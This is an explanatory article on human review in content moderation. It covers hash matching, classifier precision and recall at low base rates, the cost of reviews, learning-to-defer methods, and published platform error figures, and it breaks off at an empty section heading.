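# Human review in content moderation: correcting classifier errors and retraining on the corrections

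## How does a moderation pipeline work, and where do people decide?

Content moderation means finding posts, images and videos that break a platform's rules or the law, and removing them or limiting their reach. Large platforms receive far more uploads than their staff could review, so software does most of the searching and much of the removing. People are involved at a few points, some before the upload exists and some well after the software has acted. The sequence from upload to final decision is called a moderation pipeline.

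Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and violent extremist content place the hardest demands on a moderation pipeline, because both missed items and false flags can do serious harm. CSAM consists of images or videos of the sexual abuse or exploitation of children. Violent extremist content promotes, supports or recruits for terrorist or other violent ideological groups. When a platform misses such an item, pictures of an abused child keep circulating, or a propaganda film keeps reaching viewers. When it flags an innocent item, a parent may lose an email account and face a police inquiry, or a journalist may lose footage of a war.

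The law imposes duties on providers for both terrorism and child exploitation content. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 classes both as "priority illegal content", according to Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Act. Ofcom can also order a provider to deal with either kind through a "Technology Notice", a power covered in its *Annual Report on Notices to deal with terrorism content and/or CSEA content* (2026). In the US, a provider that knows of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) on its service must report it to the CyberTipline, a clearinghouse run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), but no law requires the provider to search for it. The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2026), a federal appeal about videos in a Google Drive account, discusses both points and contains an unusually clear description of how one company's system works.

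### Copies of what someone has already judged

When a user uploads a video, software computes its hash, a short string of characters that identifies the file, before anyone at the platform watches it. The software then looks for that hash in a hash bank, a list of hashes from items that someone has already judged to violate content rules.

An exact, or cryptographic, hash function turns a file into a random-looking string, and the smallest change to the file produces a completely different string. When two such hashes match, the files are almost certainly identical, and Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) treats the error rate as negligible. But exact hashes find only exact copies, and ordinary handling of files produces many copies that aren't exact.

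Perceptual hashes exist for those. Engineers design them so that files that look alike get hashes that are alike. Ofcom works through a toy version. Software turns an image grey, shrinks it and divides it into a five-by-five grid, then writes a 1 or a 0 for each square according to whether it is brighter or darker than the average. The image is now a string of 25 digits. To compare two images, the software measures the distance between their strings. Say a resized copy differs from the original in two digits out of 25, a distance of 0.08. If the platform has set the permitted distance at 0.10, that is a match. In symbols, an item *s* with hash *h(s)* matches the bank *D* if *D* contains some hash *h′* for which

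d(h(s), h′) ≤ ε

where *d* is the distance and *ε* the permitted distance. A platform that widens *ε* catches more altered copies and, along with them, more files that have nothing to do with the original. If it narrows *ε*, both effects reverse. Ofcom knew of no perceptual hash function in 2022 that avoided both kinds of mistake.

Working systems are more elaborate than the toy example. Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA, probably one of the oldest, in 2009, and YouTube built CSAI Match for video in 2014. Facebook released its own photo and video matching tools as open source in 2019 (*Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*).

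All of them compare pictures as visual patterns, regardless of what the pictures show. Ofcom gives the example that two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may. A hash can therefore find only a copy or near copy of something a person has already judged. A film of a new attack, or of a child whom nobody has yet identified as a victim, has no hash in any bank until someone finds it another way.

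Hash matching depends heavily on the first human judgement. At Google, according to the D.C. Circuit, a trained employee or contractor views a file and classifies it as CSAM. Google then stores the file's hash, but not the file itself, in a database, and CSAI Match compares later uploads with it. An upload can match any part of the relevant portion of the earlier video, whether it is an identical copy, a slightly modified one, or a longer video that mixes the known footage with unrelated material. For an image in a Gmail account, the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Brillhart* (2026) instead describes an exact hash, which changes if anyone alters the file in any way. In every case the software applies the earlier human judgement to the new file, so people don't have to decide again on thousands of later copies, but any mistake about the first copy is repeated too.

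Errors in a hash bank are also hard to find later. Platforms share banks, including NCMEC's for CSAM and one for terrorist content run by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body. A company that receives a hash from such a bank usually can't inspect the original picture, because possessing it may be a crime. Ofcom points out that if nobody has kept the original, a moderator may be unable to check whether a match is correct. Google says it has independent processes for verifying the quality of its own CSAM hashes, but it gives no error rate.

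### Material nobody has seen before

If the uploaded video matches nothing, the platform can still run a classifier on it. A classifier is a model that scores how likely an item is to break a given rule, and engineers train it on examples that people have labelled. Platforms use classifiers because they score patterns that many violating items share, and so can flag a video that no one has ever reviewed. Relying on these patterns also leads to a different kind of error. A false hash match happens when two files have similar fingerprints by chance, while a classifier can wrongly flag an item because its subject matter resembles a violation. For example, an innocent family photograph contains some of what an abusive one contains, and a news report on a terrorist group may contain the group's own footage.

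The platform picks a threshold, the score above which the system removes an item or sends it to a person. Platforms often use two thresholds. The system automatically removes items that score above the higher one, and items that score between the two join a queue for human review, where a person looks at each item and decides whether it breaks the rule. Where a platform sets its thresholds depends on which mistakes it is willing to accept, and companies choose differently for different harms. Google says it has people review all newly identified child sexual abuse material (CSAM) before acting on it. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a move towards "AI-first enforcement" in areas where newer AI systems have consistently outperformed the existing process in its tests, while people keep making the decisions that Meta considers most complex or consequential.

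Google's *What is CSAM?* notes that when a reviewer confirms a new video is CSAM, its hash is added to the set of known hashes, so hash matching can detect the next copy without the classifier. The reviewer's decision can also become training data for a later classifier. UK regulation is moving towards requiring both tools. Ofcom's November *Statement* (2026) recommends hash matching for terrorism content and, for certain providers, technology that can detect previously unidentified CSAM. According to CNA's *UK regulator orders tougher action on child abuse material* (2026), Ofcom expects the new duties to take effect from early 2027 if Parliament approves them.

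Users see only the end of the pipeline, when Google may show a warning, restrict some services or disable the account, depending on severity. If Google disables the account, it notifies the user, who can appeal. Google considers up to two appeals. The second can include new information and goes to a Google reviewer, after which Google closes the case.

### Counting the errors

A small invented example helps explain the terms for a classifier's mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 uploads break the rule, and the classifier flags 60 of the 1,000.

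| | Breaks the rule | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The 20 acceptable items that the classifier flagged are false positives, and the 10 violating items that it missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged items that break the rule, here 40 out of 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of violating items that the classifier flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The base rate is the share of all items that break the rule, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. The base rate on a real platform would normally be much lower, but 5% keeps the numbers readable.

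Improving precision usually lowers recall, and vice versa. If the platform raises its threshold, the classifier might flag only 30 items and be right about 27. Precision rises to 90%, but recall drops to 54% because 23 of the 50 violating items now get through.

If a perfect reviewer checks all 60 items the classifier flags at its original threshold, she releases the 20 innocent ones, and precision rises from 67% to 100%. Recall stays at 80%, because she never sees the 10 items the classifier missed. Reviewing flagged items can correct wrongful flags but not misses, which is easy to forget when a company answers worries about its software by promising that humans check the results.

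In the UK, Ofcom's draft *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), which is not yet in force, recommends that providers set up hash matching for CSAM with "an appropriate balance between precision and recall". A provider should consider how much CSAM its service is likely to contain, what share of detections are false positives, how well it can identify them, and how important it is to avoid sending false reports to crime agencies. It should review the balance at least every six months and record its reasons in writing. The draft sets no target figure for precision or recall.

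### Where people act

People make their first decisions when they write the rules, such as whether a news clip that contains terrorist footage is allowed and how a reviewer should tell it from propaganda. At Meta, people still write these rules, and Ofcom's draft codes recommend that large services record internal policies on what they allow and how they enforce it. Only rule-writers can fix a bad rule that everyone applies faithfully, though they can't fix individual cases. A better rule has no effect until reviewers have learned it and engineers have adjusted the classifier to fit.

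Reviewers of flagged items handle individual cases, and they can stop a false positive before it hurts anyone if they review the item before it is removed. How many items they see varies widely between companies. The Eleventh Circuit notes in *Brillhart* that Yahoo, in line with its policy, had a person look at every file before it reported the defendant. People had confirmed three of the four files Google reported in the same case, and hash matching had confirmed the other. Under Ofcom's draft codes, moderators should review "an appropriate proportion" of CSAM hash matches, starting with the likeliest false positives. For intimate images shared without consent, Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* call for a review the first time a file matches an unverified hash. That seems a sensible way to limit the work, since one review can catch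 a bad hash before it affects many uploads.

Detection software influences when a person sees an item, as well as whether anyone sees it at all. Google's *Fighting child sexual abuse online* says that the company uses its detection tools to prioritise reviews. A violating video with a low score may wait a long time, and reviewers will never see one that scores below the threshold unless a user reports it.

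Appeals catch some of the false positives that reviewers let through or never saw. They depend on the user learning of the decision, understanding it and thinking it worth contesting, and they come after the harm. They do little about false negatives, because someone whose violating video stayed online has no reason to complain. A successful appeal may also leave the underlying error in place. If Google reinstates an account that was suspended because of a wrong entry in a hash bank, the next person with the same file will have the same problem until someone deletes the entry. Ofcom's draft codes therefore ask for arrangements to review suspect hashes and remove them.

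Audits are the least visible of the human tasks and the only one that can show how much the system misses. An auditor draws a random sample of items, has people label each one, and compares their labels with what the system did. The sample has to include items that the system did not flag. In the invented example, a random tenth of the 940 unflagged items would contain one missed violation on average, and the platform could estimate its recall from a large enough sample of this kind. If the auditor samples only flagged items, the audit can estimate only precision. The statistical records that Ofcom's draft codes recommend for CSAM hash matching have this narrower scope, since they cover reviews of detected content and the false positives among them. An audit corrects individual items only if someone acts on its findings, and the accuracy of its labels depends on the people who make them.

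Meta says its expert teams' tasks include informing law enforcement where the law requires it. A person who checks a file before the report goes out can keep an innocent user's name away from investigators, and can mark a case as urgent when a child seems to be in immediate danger. NCMEC's analysts also look for urgent cases among the reports they receive, and they escalated more than 51,000 urgent reports in 2024, according to the Integrity Institute's *Integrity Case Study*. But a platform can also send reports that nobody there has reviewed. Brooks (2026), in *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM*, writes that hash matching and machine learning accounted for 99.57% of the content that Google reported to NCMEC in the second half of 2025. The figure describes how Google found the material, but not how much of it a person viewed before the report went out.

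*Johnson* shows how a report can reach police without human review. Google sent NCMEC 547,875 reports in 2020. The D.C. Circuit explains that sometimes an employee or contractor confirmed the match first, and sometimes CSAI Match sent the report automatically. In October 2020, CSAI Match flagged videos in Stephen Johnson's Google Drive and sent nineteen reports, which listed about 220 files and stated that no Google employee had viewed them. NCMEC's computers ran a preliminary investigation and forwarded the results to a police task force, also without human input. In December, Thomas Sullivan, a detective in Washington, opened three or four of the videos and confirmed that they were CSAM. He was the first person in a position to notice if a match was wrong. Someone at Google had judged the earlier videos that Johnson's files matched, but the court could not tell whether his files were identical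 to them or only similar. A jury convicted Johnson, and the appeals court upheld the conviction without deciding whether the detective had needed a warrant to open the videos.

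## Why does an accurate classifier still flag so much innocent content?

Because violations are rare, even an accurate classifier can fill a review queue with innocent posts. Suppose a platform receives 100 million posts, of which 10,000 break a rule, so the base rate is one in 10,000. Its classifier has a recall of 95%, so it flags 9,500 of the violating posts and misses 500. Its false positive rate is 0.1%, so it wrongly flags one in every thousand acceptable posts.

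The classifier wrongly flags a thousandth of the 99,990,000 acceptable posts, which is 99,990 posts. It also correctly flags 9,500 posts that break the rule, for a total of 109,490 flags. Its precision is therefore 8.7%, meaning more than nine flags in ten are wrong.

People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. The false positive rate is a share of the acceptable posts, while precision is a share of the flagged ones. If *b* is the base rate, *R* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

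precision = *bR* / (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When *b* is tiny, false positives make up most of the denominator. On the 1,000 uploads in the earlier example, where 5% broke the rule, this classifier would have a precision of 98%. On a test set made up half of violations, it would reach 99.9%, so a good result on such a set is a poor guide to precision on live traffic. Overall accuracy is no better a guide. The classifier in the example judges 99.9% of all posts correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would judge 99.99% correctly.

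To reach 90% precision at this base rate, the classifier could make only about 1,060 false positives, or one for every 95,000 acceptable posts. Raising the threshold might achieve that, but it would lower recall. The platform could also limit the classifier to places where violations are more common, such as posts that users have reported. Otherwise it has to pay people to review the posts the classifier flags.

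### Adding a reviewer

Suppose a reviewer looks at every flagged post, and she confirms 95% of the real violations and clears 98% of the innocent posts. She removes 9,025 violating posts and about 2,000 innocent ones, so precision rises from 9% to 82%. Recall falls from 95% to 90% because she clears 475 violations that the classifier had flagged.

This calculation assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the classifier's, so she clears 98% of the innocent posts that fooled it, just as she would clear 98% of innocent posts drawn at random. That is probably too optimistic. A news report containing a terrorist group's own footage can mislead a hurried person for the same reason it misled the software. If she clears only 80% of the innocent posts that reach her, she wrongly removes 20,000 and precision falls to 31%. If she made every mistake that the classifier made, precision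 would stay around 9%, no better than without review.

| | Violating posts removed | Innocent posts removed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 9,500 | 99,990 | 9% | 95% |
| With a reviewer, independent errors | 9,025 | 2,000 | 82% | 90% |
| With a reviewer who clears only 80% of flagged innocent posts | 9,025 | 19,998 | 31% | 90% |
| With two reviewers who must agree, independent errors | 8,574 | 40 | 99.5% | 86% |

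It can also help that reviewers and the classifier find the same posts difficult. The violations that a classifier catches are often the plain ones, and the reviewer may confirm more than 95% of those. The innocent posts cause the trouble because there are so many of them. The last row of the table looks excellent because it assumes that two reviewers err independently, which is unlikely when they received the same training and read the same guidelines.

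Reviewing the 109,490 flagged posts at one minute each takes 1,825 hours. If the 100 million posts are one day's traffic, the platform needs about 228 people who each review for a full eight hours. They spend 91% of their time on innocent posts and work about twelve minutes for each violation they remove. Reviewing all 100 million posts would take more than 200,000 people.

Real reviewers probably take longer than a minute. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) describes the system at Meta, where most of its authors worked. As of December 2021, around 15,000 reviewers handled over 2 million items a day. That is about 133 items each, or 3.6 minutes an item if every reviewer worked eight hours every day, though surely not all of them did. At 133 items a day, the queue in the example would need about 820 people.

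### Which posts are worth a person's time?

A platform can leave a post up, remove it automatically or send it to a reviewer. Let *p* be the probability that the post breaks the rule, *M* the cost of leaving up a violation, *F* the cost of removing an innocent post and *r* the cost of one review. Leaving the post up has an expected cost of *pM*, because *M* applies only if the post is a violation. Removing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Sending it to a reviewer who makes no mistakes costs *r*.

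Review therefore beats leaving the post up when *r* < *pM*, and it beats automatic removal when *r* < (1 − *p*)*F*. Putting the two conditions together, a review is worth its cost when

*r*/*M* < *p* < 1 − *r*/*F*

Suppose a review costs 1 unit, a wrong removal 20 and a missed violation 100. The platform should then leave up posts with less than a 1% probability of violating its rules, automatically remove those above 95%, and send the rest to reviewers. Without reviewers, it would have to remove every post above 17%, the point where removing a post and leaving it up have equal expected costs.

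Reviewer error narrows this range, and not evenly. Take the reviewer from the earlier example, who misses 5% of violations and wrongly confirms 2% of innocent posts. Sending her a post now costs 1 for her time, plus 5*p* for the violations she releases, plus 0.4(1 − *p*) for the innocent posts she removes. Comparing that with the other two options gives

0.015 < *p* < 0.76

The lower limit barely changes, but the upper limit drops from 95% to 76%. For a post that is 90% likely to be a violation, automatic removal has an expected loss of 2. Review has an expected loss of about 5.5, mostly because the reviewer will sometimes release a real violation, and each such release adds a loss of 100. On these numbers, having a person check every removal would make the outcome worse for posts the classifier is nearly sure are violations.

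That conclusion depends on the costs, which are moral judgements as much as accounting. If a wrong removal leads to a police inquiry, *F* might be 1,000 instead of 20, and even this fallible reviewer would be worth using up to about 99%. Google's policy of having people review all newly identified CSAM before acting makes sense if the company considers false accusations very harmful. Raising *M* reduces the lower limit. With a perfect reviewer and *M* at 10,000, it falls to 0.01%, the base rate in the example, so even an average post with no flag would be on the verge of deserving a review, and no platform has the staff to review that many posts.

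Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the company Zefr, apply similar reasoning to language models that moderate content in *LLM Performance Predictors*. They train a second, simple model to predict whether the language model's decision is correct, and they send the case to a person when that prediction falls below a threshold. They set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an error, whereas in the example above a review cost 1% as much as a miss and 5% as much as a wrong removal. Their figure is so high because they estimate the cost of an error from the business lost when customers leave. A company can defend that as a commercial estimate, but it would be a strange way to measure the harm of a missed image of child abuse or a false report to the police.

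### Turning scores into probabilities

The rule needs a probability, but a classifier produces a score. The two are the same only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 30% of the posts it scores at 0.3 violate the content policy. A classifier can rank posts very well and still be badly calibrated, in which case the thresholds will be wrong.

Rare violations make this worse. Engineers often train a classifier on a set with far more violations than live traffic contains, because a sample of live traffic would include hardly any. Suppose that half of the training set breaks the rule and that the scores are perfectly calibrated on that set. Posts with a score of 0.9 are then nine times as common among violations as among acceptable posts. In live traffic, where acceptable posts outnumber violations by 9,999 to 1, a post with that score has only about a 0.09% probability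 of breaking the rule. A platform that took 0.9 as the probability would send the post to a reviewer, or remove it if its threshold were a little lower, although with the costs above it should leave the post alone.

Engineers can correct scores after training, but the best correction varies with the task. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) compares several methods on guard models, which are language models that check the requests people send to a chatbot and the answers it returns. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant, worked better on answers. Contextual calibration, which measures a model's bias on an empty input and corrects for it, worked better on requests for most of the models. Engineers can also ask a language model to state its confidence, but Bachar and colleagues cite several studies that found such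 statements poorly calibrated. In their own tests, asking the model to reason step by step inflated its confidence and made calibration worse.

Meta also ran many models at once, each for a different kind of violation, and a score of 0.7 from a nudity model may not mean the same thing as 0.7 from a hate speech model. The company at first gave each kind of violation a fixed share of its reviewers. It later switched to a single model for all kinds, which did better overall but was less precise on some types of violation than the specialised models. Avadhanula and colleagues went back to using all the models and converted their scores to a common scale.

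Each model's range of scores is divided into bins, and the software uses reviewers' recent decisions to estimate how severe the posts in each bin were. A post then receives the highest of its rescaled scores. The software repeats the estimates every five minutes and gives older decisions less weight, because the violations and the rules keep changing.

The software learns how severe a post was only if someone reviews it. If a model's initial rating is too low, it sends few posts to reviewers, and nobody discovers that the rating should be higher. This is called a bandit problem, after the gambler who must choose between a slot machine that has paid well and one he has hardly tried. Meta's software adds a bonus to the estimate for any bin with few reviews, so that some of its posts reach a person. This helped when racist comments about black footballers followed the final of the European Championship.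 Engineers quickly wrote a rule to detect the comments, and the software used the first reviews to determine how much weight to give it.

### Who is likelier to be right?

So far we have assumed that the reviewer is equally good at every kind of post. In practice, a reviewer may know one language well and another hardly at all, and the classifier is also less accurate on some kinds of posts than others. Learning to defer is a family of methods that accounts for both the reviewer's and the classifier's weaknesses.

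Under the older approach, called rejection learning, a model can abstain from a decision but receives a fixed penalty each time. One simple version uses two thresholds, as moderation pipelines often do. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) replaces the fixed penalty with the reviewer's expected error on the item. In its example, a model is bad at recognising a skin cancer without pigment, but if the doctor is even worse at it, the model should make the diagnosis despite its uncertainty. A platform is in much the same position when its only available reviewers can't read a post's dialect.

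Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the best possible rule for the case where all mistakes cost the same and review is free. Let *Y* be the correct label, *H* the reviewer's label and *x* what the model sees of the post. The model should defer when

max P(*Y* = *y* | *x*) ≤ P(*H* = *Y* | *x*)

where the maximum runs over the possible labels *y*. In words, the model's best guess is no likelier to be right than the reviewer. Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier and the deferral rule together, so that a classifier with limited capacity can concentrate on the posts where the reviewer is weak.

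The test used 24,783 tweets that people had labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The reviewer was simulated. In one version, it gave the correct label for 75% of tweets in African-American English and 90% of other tweets, and otherwise guessed at random. The classifier alone was right about 89.5% of tweets, and the combined system about 92.9%. A simpler method, which trains the classifier separately and then compares its confidence with the reviewer's, reached 92.4%. Adding the reviewer therefore accounted for about 2.9 points of the 3.4-point gain, and the more complex training for the other 0.5.

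More worryingly, adding a fair reviewer can make a system less fair. Mozannar and Sontag measured the gap between the false positive rates for tweets in African-American English and for other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone. They then added a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate on both groups and had a gap of only 0.03. Under the simpler method, the gap for the whole system rose to 0.449. This can happen if the classifier sends its uncertain cases from one group to the reviewer, who corrects them, but makes confident errors on the other group that the reviewer never sees. A platform therefore has to measure the whole system's errors for each group, even if its reviewers are fair.

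To learn where a reviewer is weak, learning to defer also needs both her answer and the correct answer for the same posts, and platforms may not have both. If a platform records her answer as the correct one, her error appears to be zero on every post. Madras and colleagues prove that learning to defer reduces to rejection learning when the reviewer's expected error is the same on every item. Such a platform therefore gains nothing from the more elaborate method until it pays for an independent check of its reviewers.

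### The order of the queue

The burden of a review also depends on the queue. When the queue is empty, a review takes a few minutes of someone's time. When it is full, every post that joins it also makes others wait, and the violations among them stay up longer. Suppose that this raises the burden of a review from 1 unit to 5. With a perfect reviewer, the posts worth reviewing then narrow from those with a 1–95% chance of being violations to those with a 5–75% chance. A platform that keeps its thresholds fixed will overload its reviewers on busy days and leave them idle on quiet ones.

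*Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) makes this criticism of existing practice, which it says typically relies on static thresholds. It proposes that the software jointly decide which posts to admit to the queue, in what order people see them and what to learn from their answers. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) extends the idea to language models and treats the burden of asking a person as changing with the state of the queue. Both papers are largely theoretical. Facebook's researchers had already used queueing theory and simulation to run the company's review system, as Makhijani, Gocmen and colleagues describe in *QUEST* (2021).

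Once posts are in the queue, probability alone is a poor way to order them. A mild insult that is almost certainly a violation can wait longer than a possible terrorist video that is spreading quickly. Meta scores each post with what it calls integrity value:

integrity value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

Severity depends on the rule that the post breaks and is zero if it breaks none. The software has to estimate it before the review. The constant added to expected views can move a severe post ahead of a widely seen one. Suppose one hypothetical post has a severity of 10 and 100 expected views, and another has a severity of 2 and 5,000 expected views. Without a constant, the widely seen post scores 10,000 and the severe one only 1,000. With a constant of 2,000, the severe post scores higher, at 21,000 to 14,000. Without the constant, an abuse image sent to a handful of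 people would hardly ever reach the front of the queue.

Reviewers can prevent only future views of a post, so Meta gives priority to posts whose integrity value is changing fastest. A post that is spreading quickly now is reviewed before one that has already received most of its views. Avadhanula and colleagues borrow this idea from research on job scheduling.

Meta tested the system over twelve days in August 2021, with 963,908 reviews under the new method and 1,184,526 under the old one. With the same reviewer capacity, integrity value rose by 13%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9% to 25.2%, so the true gain could be close to zero or nearly double the estimate. Meta estimates that the old method would have needed 780,000 more hours of human review a year to match the new one. Innocent posts add nothing to integrity value, and wrongly removing one doesn't lower it, so the test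 doesn't show whether the new ordering changed the number of people whose posts Meta removed by mistake.

### How precise are real platforms?

In late 2025 Meta began publishing the precision of its removals, which it calls enforcement precision. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives precision for that quarter as above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives averages of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. At the end of 2025, false positives more than doubled for what Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) calls "a very brief period". Meta blames a bug but doesn't say how long the period lasted or which rules the bug affected.

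The 9% in the worked example isn't comparable to these figures, which are ten times better. It is the precision of one classifier's flags before anyone reviews them. Meta's figure describes final actions, after the company has set its thresholds and people have reviewed part of the content.

To estimate precision, Meta samples the content it has acted on and has people label each item as violating or not. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), two people may label the same item, with a third to break a tie. Meta gives a 95% range around the result to account for sampling error. The method is sound, and a random sample of about 3,100 items is enough to estimate a precision near 91% to within one percentage point either way.

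Meta's 91% precision figure pools removals under all its rules, so it doesn't show how often the company is right when it removes a post as terrorist propaganda. If 95% of removals fell under common rules with 93% precision, and the other 5% under a rule with only 53% precision, the pooled figure would still be 91%. The sample of 3,100 would contain about 155 removals under the weaker rule, enough to measure its precision only to within eight percentage points either way.

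The result also depends on the people who label the sample, and Meta admits they are sometimes wrong. If the reviewer from the worked example checked a set of removals that were 91% correct, she would approve only about 87% of the set. Her errors alone would shift the figure by roughly as much as Instagram's apparent improvement between 2025 and 2026. A related measure appeared to show adult nudity rising on Instagram in late 2025, which Meta attributed to changes in reviewer training and workflows that affected how people labelled the samples.

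Like any audit of removed items alone, Meta's sample also can't show violations the platform missed. A platform could raise its precision by removing only the most blatant violations. Meta publishes prevalence, an estimate of the share of views that go to violating content, but that is different from recall.

Meta's report for the third quarter of 2025 says that less than 0.1% of all content was "removed incorrectly" and that about one removal in ten was an error. Both can be true, because the first figure is a share of everything people posted and the second is a share of what Meta removed. For example, if people posted 200 billion items and Meta removed 0.5% of them, that would be 1 billion removals. If one in ten of those were wrong, Meta would have removed 100 million items by mistake, or 0.05% of everything posted.

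The first figure is close to useless as a measure of accuracy. Meta removed less than 1% of all content, so the error would have stayed below 1% even if every removal had been wrong. The classifier in the worked example also wrongly flags only about 0.1% of all posts, yet more than 90% of its flags are mistakes. *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, an article by Nightingale on the partisan site The Post Millennial, attributes to Meta a count of at least 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram for the quarter. Meta's own summary doesn't include those counts. If they are right, the two platforms together had more than half a million false positives a day.

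TikTok instead reports how many removed videos it later reinstates. For April to June 2026, it reported removing about 188.3 million of more than 42.2 billion videos, according to allAfrica's *Kenya*. It reinstated about 6.3 million after successful appeals. Automated systems accounted for 97.4% of the removals, the highest share so far. Staff review the more complex and disputed cases, including videos that users report, according to 1news.az's *TikTok removed about 600,000 videos in Azerbaijan*. The earlier quarters in the table come from Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*, IT-Online, and ARY News' *TikTok Releases Q1 2026 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* (2026).

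| Quarter | Videos removed | Removed by automation | Reinstated | Reinstated as a share of removals | News source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 204.5 million | 91% | 9.0 million | 4.4% | Lanka Business Online |
| Q4 2025 | 175.3 million | 87% | 8.4 million | 4.8% | IT-Online |
| Q1 2026 | 184.0 million | 97% | 8.8 million | 4.8% | ARY News |
| Q2 2026 | 188.3 million | 97% | 6.3 million | 3.3% | allAfrica |

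In a response to criticism of its moderation, TikTok (2026) cited its reinstatement rate for late 2025, "fewer than 5%", as data about its accuracy. That rate would equal the error rate only if everyone whose video TikTok wrongly removed appealed and won. If one removal in ten were wrong and a third of those users got their videos back, the reinstatement rate would be 3.3%, which is what TikTok reported for the second quarter of 2026. Its precision would then be 90%, about the same as Meta's.

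The number of reinstatements isn't a strict minimum for the number of errors either. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* notes that the company also restores content when circumstances change, so the original removal wasn't necessarily wrong. TikTok may remove a video in one quarter and restore it in a later one. The drop from 4.8% to 3.3% in 2026 could mean that the software improved, that fewer people appealed or that TikTok granted fewer appeals. The number of appeals would help separate these explanations, but none of the news accounts gives it. A random sample of removals, like the one Meta draws, would provide more direct evidence because it would include removals that nobody appealed.

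## What context do classifiers miss in violent extremist content?

Suppose an armed group films its fighters leading captured soldiers away, adds a commander's speech and puts the video online. A recruiter reposts it as propaganda to attract new members. A television station shows the same footage to report that the group has taken a town. A human rights archive keeps a copy with the date and place, because the video may identify the men who later shot the prisoners. An opponent of the group shares it in disgust, and a satirist dubs a silly song over the speech. All of them except the satirist could upload exactly the same file, but a platform should remove only the recruiter's post. Some of the others may need a warning screen.

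A classifier that processes only a video's images, sound and on-screen text may be able to establish that an extremist group made it and that it contains violence. The video alone doesn't show who is posting it, what the caption means to that person's followers, or what has just happened locally. Engineers can supply some of this context by including data such as captions and account histories. *Using AI to monitor the internet for terror content is inescapable* (Macdonald, Mattheis and Wells) describes tools that look at an account's age and at abnormal volumes of posts. It also points out that algorithms have difficulty with irony and dialect, and that training data become outdated quickly as terrorists adopt new terms and discuss new events.

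Some posts include no explanation for a classifier or a human reviewer to use. Meta keeps a confidential list of "designated" organisations and people, and since December 2023 its rules have prohibited "unclear or contextless references" to those it considers most dangerous. Under that rule, Meta would remove a photograph of such a person posted without a caption. Users have to make their purpose clear, which is awkward for an archivist who leaves out commentary to keep the record neutral.

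Moderation may miss satire even when the picture contains a visible clue. Jillian York's *The moderation of extremist content is prone to error, causing real-world harm* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes a picture, posted by an Emirati journalist in 2017, of Hassan Nasrallah, then the leader of Hezbollah, under a rainbow Pride flag. Although its rules allowed satire, the platform removed the picture because Nasrallah was a designated terrorist. York doesn't say whether a person or software made the mistake, and either could have. Reviewers had to memorise many faces and decide in seconds, while a classifier needs training examples that teach it to give weight to the flag.

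### Removing evidence of war crimes

The International Criminal Court has used videos from social media to seek the arrest of Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander accused of murder. Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable*, a 2020 investigation of lost evidence, reports that the court based its warrants largely on seven videos of killings. Al-Werfalli's own unit had posted some of them. A platform that removed those videos as propaganda would have judged the people who posted them correctly, but it would also have kept the videos from investigators.

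YouTube introduced machine-learning software to find objectionable videos in June 2017. Over the following months it shut about 180 channels connected with Syria, Hadi al-Khatib, co-founder of the Syrian Archive, told The New Arab. The archive, which preserves footage of the war, persuaded YouTube to restore about 20 of the channels, which held about 400,000 videos. By 2021, it had helped restore more than 650,000 videos, according to Rudaw. The first 20 channels averaged about 20,000 videos each, and one wrong decision about a channel removes everything on it, so there were fewer wrong decisions than restored videos.

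Sarah El Deeb, an Associated Press reporter, told Texas Public Radio (2017) that the software only reported videos to human reviewers, who then decided whether to remove them. If YouTube followed that procedure, its reviewers approved removals that the company later reversed, so both the software and the reviewers were at fault. The software's mistakes aren't surprising, because a bystander's film of violence by Islamic State (ISIS) has much in common with the ISIS videos that EFF, Syrian Archive and Witness give as an example of training data.

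Human Rights Watch also checked how much of the material cited in its own reports was still online and collected similar counts from the Syrian Archive and its sister project for Yemen.

| Collection, 2020 | Items checked | No longer online | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch, links to Facebook, Twitter and YouTube | 5,396 | 619 | 11% |
| Syrian Archive, YouTube videos | 1,748,358 | 361,061 | 21% |
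| Syrian Archive, tweets | 1,039,566 | 121,178 | 12% |
| Yemeni Archive, YouTube videos | 444,199 | 61,236 | 14% |
| Yemeni Archive, tweets | 192,998 | 15,860 | 8% |

Platforms did not remove everything in the third column, though these figures are often quoted as if they had. Some users deleted their own posts or made them private, and the error messages rarely gave a reason. Nobody can work out how much of the loss is due to moderation without a comparison with ordinary videos of the same age. The videos that YouTube restored are better evidence of error, because the company reversed its own decisions.

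### When reviewers or rules are at fault

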